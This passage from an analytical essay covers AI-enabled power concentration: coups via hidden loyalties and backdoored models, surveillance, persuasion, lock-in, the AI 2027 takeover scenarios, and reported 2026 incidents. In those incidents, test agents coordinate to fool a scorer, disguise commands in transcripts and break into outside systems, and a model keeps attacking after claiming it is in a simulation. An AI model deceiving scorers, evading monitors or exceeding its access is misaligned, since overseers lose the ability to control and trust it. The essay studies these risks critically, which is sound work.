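In each of those cases, soldiers and officials had to cooperate. The need for their cooperation also protects elections and courts today. For example, a judge can order a government to pay, but someone else has to enforce the order. AI could reduce that need for cooperation.

### Whether people would act in time

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' treat people as onlookers. In these accounts, nearly every social reaction makes the problem worse, and hardly anyone organises against it. Jedlička expects major conflict, possibly well before machines can do everything, because people will react to what they think is coming. Professionals who fear for their jobs may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation.

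Some people have already gone on hunger strike against AI development, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed them to write scripts. A strike over the same demands would have much less force once studios could produce scripts without them.

The Luddites are a partly encouraging precedent, because protests against machines may have helped to change who could vote even though they failed to stop the machines. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects were often short-lived, but Acemoglu and Robinson count both movements among the unrest that led to the electoral reform of 1832. The gains came slowly, since the reform brought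 the electorate to only 813,000 and left about 23 million people without a vote.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that noticing the danger would be enough to prevent it. A country that limited AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that didn't, and people could end up with the least power in the strongest economies. Jedlička replies that countries will respond differently. The European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may absorb job losses better than the United States. Some people would also defend the new order because their living depended on AI companies, so there would be people on both sides of the conflict.

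Both sides may be right at different times. Jedlička's case is strongest in the next few years, while people can still strike and governments need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' argument gets stronger as that leverage disappears. Protest is therefore most likely to work if it wins lasting rights before most people have lost their jobs, although the danger is harder to see then.

### Living on a payment that others can stop

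A government funded by taxes on wages needs people to work. If it paid people's living costs from AI income instead, it would no longer need anything from them, but they would need its payment every month. Workers who quarrel with an employer can look for another job, but people may have nowhere else to go if they quarrel with their only source of income. The government could use this power selectively, for example by delaying payments to people who joined a protest, and others might then decide to stay at home.

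Even a democratic government may cut a payment that people have come to expect. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of that year's oil dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Two years later, voters elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. Most Alaskans had other income in the meantime, but people who lived entirely on such a payment would find it much harder to wait two years for an election.

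If American output rose tenfold, a basic income would take only about 2 percent of it, so rulers might have little reason to stop supporting everyone. Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition between countries have no natural stopping point. Competition seems unlikely to force a country to let its people starve for such a small saving, so this reply is not very convincing when applied to a basic income. It is more convincing when applied to a generous share of the wealth, which would cost rulers much more. Even if support were cheap, a government could still withhold it to punish its opponents.

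A constitutional right to the payment, or a formula that adjusts it automatically, would make it harder to stop. *Crisis without Collapse* describes both rules as ways to make a promise last after the threat behind it has passed. Shares in people's own names would go further, because the income would not depend on a yearly political decision. But owners still need courts to protect their property, and wealth doesn't guarantee political power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite being far stronger at the start.

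Shares would still help. A family that could sell some could manage for a few months without a government payment, which would make it easier to join a protest.

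## How a few people could use AI to take power and keep it

Soldiers and officials who refuse orders may still protect people who have lost their economic leverage. If machines did those jobs, a small group could seize power without waiting for citizens to lose their influence gradually. The group would then have to govern people who hadn't chosen it and stop anyone from removing it. Economists have measured how AI helps an existing regime govern, but claims that AI could help anyone take power, or keep it for centuries, are still predictions.

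### Why coups need so many people

Coup plotters rarely control a whole army. They need a few units to seize key places and most of the others not to intervene, so each officer has to guess what the rest will do. Powell and Thyne's *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) counts 457 attempts, about half of which succeeded.

Some of the best-known attempts to seize power failed partly because troops refused or were reluctant to carry them out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were visibly reluctant, and within hours 190 lawmakers got into the building and voted unanimously to end martial law.

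Suppose a plan needs ten commanders, and each is 90 percent likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

If machines that always obey replace seven of the ten, the chance rises to $0.9^{3}$, or 73 percent. Real commanders watch one another, so one refusal can lead to several more. Plotters also risk a leak each time they approach someone, but they don't have to recruit machines.

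### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

In Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, began by discussing how coups work without AI. His report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

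A head of government could build a loyal workforce openly, by replacing officials and soldiers with AI to save money. If the systems followed all of the leader's orders, even illegal ones, the leader could ignore a court ruling and nobody would be left to object. AI would have to replace only part of the army. Davidson and his colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when the other forces didn't intervene.

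Robots are still too expensive for most physical work, so human soldiers and police officers would probably remain for years after machines had taken over desk jobs. Armed drones could shorten that period. During the 2026 conflict with Iran, the American military said that it used advanced AI tools but that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Leaving final decisions to people means someone can still refuse, though a person who must approve a machine's choices very quickly may rarely refuse.

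Hidden loyalties would be harder to notice. A company head, or an engineer with enough access, could train a model to behave normally until a chosen moment and then serve them. If the army had bought the model, that person would already have loyal AI systems inside it. And if AI did most AI research, the model could pass its hidden loyalty on to its successors.

Parts of this have worked in experiments. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed was the only one without access to the model's training data or its weights, the numbers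 that determine its behaviour. A government department that rents a model from a company usually lacks that access too.

At least one clumsy case of secret tampering has also occurred. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok started mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed almost at once, but if an AI's hidden loyalty affected its behaviour only during a coup, they would have no chance to notice it beforehand.

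Exclusive access would let a few people use much stronger AI than anyone else has, for example to plan operations, break into computers or design weapons. Recursive self-improvement makes this more dangerous because it widens a company's lead. If AI made research ten times faster, a company three months ahead of its rivals would be ahead by what used to be two and a half years of progress. The company would also have enough chips to run an enormous number of copies of the model.

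Anyone who tried this would have to trust the AI completely. A commenter in the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that a human coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, since the plotters couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control. That risk ought to discourage a careful plotter, but it may not discourage someone who expects to lose power or go to prison if they do nothing.

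Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders test for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. Refusals built into a model would partly replace those of soldiers, but only if the people in charge of the model couldn't remove them.

### Elected leaders who weaken the checks on them

Many modern autocrats won an election and then used their office to weaken the courts, the press and the civil service. AI could also help a leader do this without any single event that people would recognise as a coup, because replacing uncooperative officials with software can look like ordinary administrative reform.

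V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that collects expert ratings of countries' institutions, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies at the end of 2024 in its *Democracy Report 2025*. Autocracies outnumbered democracies for the first time in more than twenty years, and about 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies. Forty-five countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic, and freedom of expression was getting worse in 44.

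In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) dispute that the decline is so broad. They looked at measures that depend less on expert judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline in democracy over the previous decade. Experts may have grown more pessimistic, or leaders may have found ways to weaken democracy that election results don't show. The two accounts are easier to reconcile for individual countries, where the damage is sometimes plain, than for the world average.

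V-Dem traces the decline back well before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused much of it. The figures are more useful as a description of the world powerful AI is entering, where many leaders already face weak courts and frightened newspapers. Elections can still reverse the decline. Poland's ruling party lost its majority in 2023, after eight years in which it put loyal judges on the country's highest courts and turned public television into a government mouthpiece.

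### An AI company that refused the Pentagon

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought over whether the company could restrict how the military used its model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the chronology from a court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term.

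TechRadar's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* reports that Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei refused on 26 February. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

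The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the armed forces, not a technology company, should decide how to defend the country. This argument deserves weight because a company that could veto military operations would have a great deal of unelected power. According to Fox News, the Pentagon's spokesman also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said it objected only to those two broad uses.

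American law already allows government agencies to buy detailed records about people, including where their phones have been, from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. A brief by two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI to it. Analysts once had to choose whom to look up, but a model could combine everyone's records, and "any lawful use" might permit that.

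Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on 26 March, but in April the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. declined to suspend a separate designation. The court said the company faced "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while the Pentagon needed AI during an active conflict (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*). The court also said in its order that Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation.

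Over the summer a judge in the California case found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism. The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority's reason was that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

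That fear is a version of the hidden-loyalty problem. An army has good reason to worry that its software will obey the manufacturer, and citizens have good reason to worry that it will carry out any order the government considers lawful. Training a model to refuse certain orders protects citizens but worries the army, so the practical issue is who decides which orders it refuses and whether everyone can read those rules.

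Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit in October to reconsider, and warned that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

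Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon could still get AI after the refusal. According to a statement by Anthropic, the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI at about the same time as the designation. The officers of the Alpha Group could stop an attack by refusing because the plotters had few other units capable of it, but a company's refusal has much less effect when a competitor will supply a similar model within days.

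### Who can use the strongest models

Governments can also decide who else gets a model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that a June executive order set up an arrangement, which the order calls voluntary, for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release.

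These powers can help prevent a takeover or help carry one out. A government that can withdraw a model can stop a company whose AI has become dangerous. It can also deny that model to the public, courts and its opponents while keeping other systems for itself. Thirty days of early access is a small advantage now, since time horizons grow by only about a fifth in a month. If AI research ran ten times faster, 30 days would bring as much progress as ten months do now.

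In September AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Based on the four-team experiment, auditors with access to weights and training data would have a fair chance of finding a hidden loyalty. But the companies made these promises to the president, and an audit of a company wouldn't necessarily reveal what the executive branch does with the models it buys.

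Competition makes exclusive access to the best AI difficult. Several American companies have models of similar strength, and Chinese companies publish the weights of theirs, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these open-weight models were about three months behind the leaders on average. Journalists, opposition parties and foreign governments would therefore have AI nearly as good as a would-be ruler's.

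Open models that are nearly as good as the leading ones may still not be enough protection. A newspaper that downloads an open model might run a hundred copies, while a leading company can run millions. If research sped up, open models that stayed the same number of months behind would also fall further behind in ability. Open weights protect much better against a monopoly than against misuse, because anyone who has the weights, including plotters, can remove a model's training to refuse.

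### What facial recognition did for China's police

The best evidence on how AI helps a regime govern comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched local unrest with government contracts and the output of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition software. The data included 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*.

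Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. In prefectures where unrest was one standard deviation higher, police purchases were 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies, here between places and times. Purchases had hardly risen beforehand, so the police were mostly reacting to protests rather than anticipating them.

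It is harder to tell whether the software works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which police can't control. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, thunder or rain can affect whether a local protest happens. The researchers could then check whether weather that favours protest led to fewer protests in places where the police already had more AI.

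An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone didn't have this effect, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools or banks, so the result isn't simply a sign of better-run local governments. The estimate for AI without cameras is imprecise, and in its simplest version the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about a half.

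A year after buying AI, police forces also hired fewer new officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a modest, early form of what Davidson and his colleagues fear, because it leaves fewer officers on the street who might hesitate to act against a crowd.

Controlling unrest also helped the industry. Within two years of a first police contract from a place with recent unrest, companies were producing 48.6 percent more software, some of it for ordinary commercial customers. They also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Government spending on repression thus funded some of the industry's innovation, although economists have often argued that autocracy discourages innovation because inventors fear that the state will take what they build.

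Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their counts of unrest come from news reports, which censors can affect, though the results were similar for more and less politically sensitive protests. People could still protest despite the surveillance. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later tracked down some of the demonstrators, which may have made others less willing to join future protests.

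### Reading every message

Police can use facial recognition to identify people who attended a protest, and they could use language models to identify people who are thinking of organising one. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and far more informers to watch 16 million people, yet it could read or listen to only a small fraction of what people wrote and said.

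Suppose a government today collected 10,000 words (about 13,000 tokens) a day from each of 16 million people. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read all of it for about $210,000 a day, or $76 million a year. The same money would pay about 1,500 officials $50,000 a year each.

Such a system would make a lot of mistakes. If one person in 10,000 were planning a protest in a country of 16 million, a model that judged 99 percent of people correctly would find nearly all of the 1,600 organisers but also accuse about 160,000 others. A democracy couldn't accuse that many innocent people. A dictatorship might not mind frightening them, but punishing loyal citizens creates enemies, so it would probably use a second, more careful model to shorten the list. No published study has yet measured what language models add to political surveillance, so extending the argument from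 cameras to messages is a small extrapolation.

### Changing what people believe

A regime needs less force if people support it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), 19 models discussed 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to each person made little difference. The models persuaded mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

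*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested how well chatbots could persuade voters in real elections. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Political messages normally have much smaller effects.

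The participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters wouldn't do by choice. Rival campaigns can also use the same tools, so their efforts may partly cancel out. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with a model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth for at least two months. Citizens with access to honest AI might therefore become harder to deceive.

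A ruler who controlled every widely used chatbot wouldn't face any competition. Protests, like coups, depend on what people expect others to do, so instead of converting opponents, the ruler may only need to convince each one that hardly anyone else agrees with them. The experiments tested chatbots in open societies, so they can't show how well this would work.

### Whether such a regime could last

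Dictatorships have so far been temporary. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, attributes this to outside competition, internal resistance and problems of succession. Lock-in would require AI to remove all of these for a very long time. If a regime has the same chance $p$ of falling each year, it survives $n$ years with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime needs its risk of losing power each year to be below about 0.07 percent, or one in 1,400. At 1 percent a year, it would have an even chance of lasting only 69 years, about as long as the Soviet Union lasted.

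The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known argument about keeping power before modern AI, in his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). He calls succession "the key to longevity" (Econlib, 2005). Stalin and Mao kept their systems going until they died, and then less committed successors relaxed them. Caplan thought successors lose faith partly because they can see that freer countries are doing better, and under a world government there would be no freer countries to see.

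He estimates a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more (Econlib, 2008). In the chapter he lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if only one is left. He admits these are guesses, but they show how heavily his argument relies on the absence of rivals.

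Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* how AI could address the other causes of collapse. A ruler could store a detailed record of the regime's goals, or even a system that reasons as the ruler does, and have AI pursue those goals indefinitely. There would be no succession, because the system wouldn't die. Machines that follow the stored goals would do the work of the officials and soldiers who might otherwise defect. If a machine began to drift from those goals, others could compare it with the original and replace it.

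Computers already preserve information in a similar way. Suppose each copy of a file has a chance $\varepsilon$ of becoming corrupted in a year, and a computer keeps three copies and repairs any that disagrees with the other two. The file is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of roughly

$$3\varepsilon^2$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, that is about one in 330,000, and more copies reduce it much further.

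The calculation assumes that copies fail independently. If all three contain the same mistake, the computer can't detect it by comparing them. A regime's machines could all misunderstand what its founder wanted or, once the world had changed, interpret a rule in a way the founder never imagined. Known technology looks sufficient to store goals accurately for a million years, but not to build AI that keeps acting on them as intended, which nobody can yet do reliably with the models of 2026.

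Supporters of the idea acknowledge that it is incomplete. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, the writer Holden Karnofsky calls his own treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, object more generally that evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't support the whole path. The Chinese data, for example, show that AI can help police suppress protest, but not that it could prevent a split among the rulers, let alone that a regime could survive for a thousand years.

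A ruler might also not want lock-in. A ruler who hands authority to a system that nobody can change can't correct it later, and a founder who lives a very long time may develop different views. But rivals could push even a hesitant ruler towards lock-in if the alternative were to let a successor dismantle everything.

Other countries remain the largest obstacle. Clare thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world. The United States and China both have strong AI companies and nuclear weapons, so neither could easily conquer the other, even with better models. A rapid intelligence explosion in one country could change that, for instance if it produced reliable defences against nuclear missiles. Without such a lead, a regime could use AI to control one country for longer than past dictators did, but its officials could still compare life at home with life abroad.

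## Outcomes in which machines rule, people merge with them, or change stays slow

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with machines relies on those machines to obey, as does anyone else who gives them important work. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, but only if it stayed docile. If it didn't, people might no longer decide who gets the wealth or who governs.

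### How people could lose control

To stop a dangerous machine, people have to notice what it is doing, work out how to stop it and persuade enough others to act. These are cognitive tasks, so machines would do them better once people can no longer compete. A machine could then work out which evidence would alarm its overseers and avoid producing it. People could still cut the power, but only if they realised the danger in time.

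Such a machine wouldn't have to hate people to act against their interests. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that extra resources and continued operation can help a system achieve many goals, so it might seek both at people's expense while pursuing something else. They add that this depends on the system and the limits on it, and that not every capable AI would seek power.

A machine's aims might differ from its makers' because of how companies train models. Training strengthens behaviour that scores well, but testers can score only what they can check. A model that lies only when nobody can catch it would therefore get the same score as one that is always honest.

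*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turns this argument into a detailed story. An American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. In late 2027 the company's oversight committee must decide whether to keep relying on its best model, Agent-4, despite fears that the model has the wrong aims. The story has two endings, one for each decision.

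In the first ending, the company keeps racing. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. Agent-5 then builds a tool for reading models' thoughts, which passes every test but falsely shows Agent-5 to be harmless. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a pause, and the American president refuses because his side is winning. During 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each warn their own military about the other country's weapons. Both governments let AI run special economic zones, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

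In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty and replace themselves with a shared successor that secretly keeps the aims of both. The successor cures most diseases and ends poverty. By 2030 its factories need the land where people live, and it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory shared by half a million copies of Agent-4, so the copies have to write to one another in English, which weaker models can read. Researchers use the lies they find to train a lie detector, and the company brings in several dozen outside experts. A very small number of people stay in control. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the scenario's two endings as human extinction and an "irreversible concentration of power".

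The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, was more pessimistic. Its *Thoughts on AI 2027* describes the race as the only realistic ending and the slowdown as full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

Kokotajlo and colleagues never expected events to follow their story exactly. Eli Lifland, one of them, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they made it as plausible as they could for its level of detail, although each added detail makes a story less likely. Errors in the details therefore don't refute the general argument.

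A better objection is that people give Agent-5 most of its power. At the end of 2027 it avoids an open coup because people could still shut it down. It wins only after the committee gives it more autonomy, generals take people out of military decisions and governments waive their rules for its factories. People could refuse at any of these points. Kokotajlo and colleagues answer that refusing would look foolish each time, because the AI would be useful, nothing bad would have happened yet and a rival would be close behind. That is believable for a company or an army in a race, but less so for every government at once.

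Extinction also needs more explanation than loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people live in many places and different circumstances, so even an unprecedented disaster might leave survivors. They treat permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome, in which people survive but can never regain influence over the future. In the race ending, people lose control more than two years before they die, and a machine that needed less land might have left them alive.

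### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI models broke into real companies' systems while developers were testing the models' hacking skills. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). One of them, Ajeya Cotra, described the findings in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026).

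OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack. Most of the attackers were looking for information that would help them fool an automatic scorer, because they believed it would check whether they had got their answers in the intended way. Cotra had assumed they were trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had already discovered how to get any answer.

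Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn how the scorer worked. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, but people investigating an incident rely on the same transcripts.

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expected that agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company by about February 2027. Those copies could then weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually gain control of its research.

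The percentage is an impression, since nobody has a scale for measuring progress towards a takeover. The remaining steps also require an aim that outlasts the test, which the agents didn't show. Their willingness to sacrifice their own scores comes closest, but the group was still trying to beat the test. Cotra notes that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people. She worries that future agents could, and that the next such attack might be harder to discover.

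In four incidents, Anthropic's models entered outside systems during tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the worst incident to be one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't.

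Anthropic tested whether that belief mattered by restarting the model from points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped by itself once it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most reruns of that case.

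Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It called the behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue. This is much less than a plan to take power, but it bears on the argument about control because a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning for signs of sabotage would have missed the incident. The reasoning led the monitor to classify the attack as only a simulation.

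Security experts were more inclined to blame ordinary carelessness. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had "not gone rogue" and had simply cheated at its task. He spoke before the investigators described the message board, but their account of the motive supports him. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents could help OpenAI defend itself by drawing investigators' attention away from how managers set up the tests.

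A company can be careless and its model also dangerous. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. But isolation works best for tests, because customers pay for agents that can use the internet, send messages and change files. Once a model is in use, its safety depends much more on how it behaves with that access.

The break-ins therefore support some parts of the takeover argument. Agents have coordinated against their instructions, deceived a scorer and done real damage while pursuing an ordinary task. But none of the incidents shows a model with lasting aims of its own, or a model that people could not switch off.

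### Handing power to a benevolent AI

Some people who build AI would accept losing control to a benevolent machine. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone at a large AI lab who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative once superintelligence existed and thought it was better than everyone dying. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo had found that many people there consider this one of the better outcomes.

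The argument for letting machines rule is that if a machine could govern far better than people, keeping people in charge would mean accepting wars, poverty and disease that the machine could have prevented. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, would let a godlike AI that people had found to be fully aligned "choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". People in San Francisco call this kind of transfer of power a handover.

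According to Teslo, the most concrete account of a handover is *AI 2040*, a plan by the *AI 2027* group. As Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. Researchers spend a decade cautiously learning to align AI, while governments spread AI's power widely and keep the process reversible. Thomas Larsen, a member of the group, told Axios for *First look* (2026) that the current path could fit the same development into one year.

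Teslo objects that even these hopeful plans leave little room for people to govern themselves. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean under an AI ruler, or when most of humanity would have agreed to have one. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

The race ending of *AI 2027* illustrates that doubt. In 2029 people have cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income, and most of them wrongly believe the AI is safe. They would see the same things if it were safe, so even many years of good results can't show whether an AI ruler is kind or is waiting until it no longer needs people's trust.

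People already let judges and central bankers make decisions they couldn't make as well themselves, but they can change the law or replace the officials. A reversible handover to machines would keep that option, though it might be hard to use after a few decades because people would have to take over systems that none of them had ever run. If the handover became permanent, it would meet Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of disempowerment, which they count as a catastrophe even when everyone is prosperous.

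Nobody knows how many AI developers want a handover. Teslo's evidence comes from conversations, and she accepts that working on a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. But her objection doesn't depend on how many do. Some people would prefer a human government even if a machine governed better, just as many prefer to watch human chess players. A permanent handover would take that choice away from them.

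### Joining with the machines

Merging with machines is supposed to let people avoid choosing between ruling them and obeying them. Kurzweil expects microscopic robots in the brain to connect it to computers in the cloud, where most of a person's thinking will eventually happen. He thinks this will multiply human intelligence a billionfold by 2045.

Musk cofounded Neuralink in 2016 to build brain implants, partly so that people could keep up with AI. He argues that the main obstacle is bandwidth, because people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it slowly through their fingers. Neuralink's first patient, a paralysed man who received an implant in 2024, learned to move a computer cursor by thought.

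Altman wrote in his 2017 essay *The Merge* that people had already begun to merge with machines through phones and social media. He thought they would either find a good way to merge or become a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Altman has since cofounded Merge Labs, another company working on links between brains and computers.

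A faster connection may not help much, because thinking itself is slow. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that people type, talk and play games at about 10 bits per second, although their senses take in roughly a billion. If that is the speed of thought, an implant could restore a paralysed person's ability to communicate but couldn't make anyone think as fast as a machine.

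Suppose a machine makes a decision in one second, using 1,000 steps of a millisecond each. If one of those steps goes through a human brain and takes half a second, the whole decision takes almost 50 percent longer. The delay is worthwhile only if the brain does that step better. Past the threshold the brain wouldn't, so a merged mind would win more often by ignoring its human part. Similarly, in chess, people who steered programs had less and less to add as the programs improved.

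Merging with machines makes more sense as a way to keep people in control of what the machines pursue than as a way to compete. The brain would decide what the combined mind wanted, and the machine would work out how to get it. But a person could also tell a separate machine what they wanted, without surgery. An implant would be better only if it could detect wishes that people can't put into words, or if it prevented anyone from turning the machine against its owner. Neither is likely if a company can update the software.

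Gradual merger also leaves open how much of the person would survive. If 99.9 percent of a mind's thinking took place in computers, losing the brain might barely affect how the mind behaved. Kurzweil would regard the result as the same person in another form, but someone who shares Schneider's doubts about identity might regard it as a machine that had replaced the person.

### Replacement as a success

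A few people would welcome that replacement. Teslo quotes Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests in her essay *The Silicon Man* that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and that people are an intermediate step. In 2014 Musk wrote that he hoped people were not just the bootloader for digital superintelligence. But on 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

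Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace people, although the post doesn't say whether people would still exist. Teslo reports that outright support for replacement seems uncommon even in San Francisco.

The usual argument for replacement is that a life's value doesn't depend on being human. If machines could be wiser and happier than people and live in far greater numbers, a future without people might contain more of everything that matters. On this view, machines would be humanity's children, and parents hope their children will surpass them.

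Nobody yet knows whether machines can be happy, or experience anything at all. If they can't, people would have died out for a civilisation that nobody could enjoy. Even if machines do have experiences, and we think of them as our children, people wouldn't need to die out for them, because the universe has room for both.

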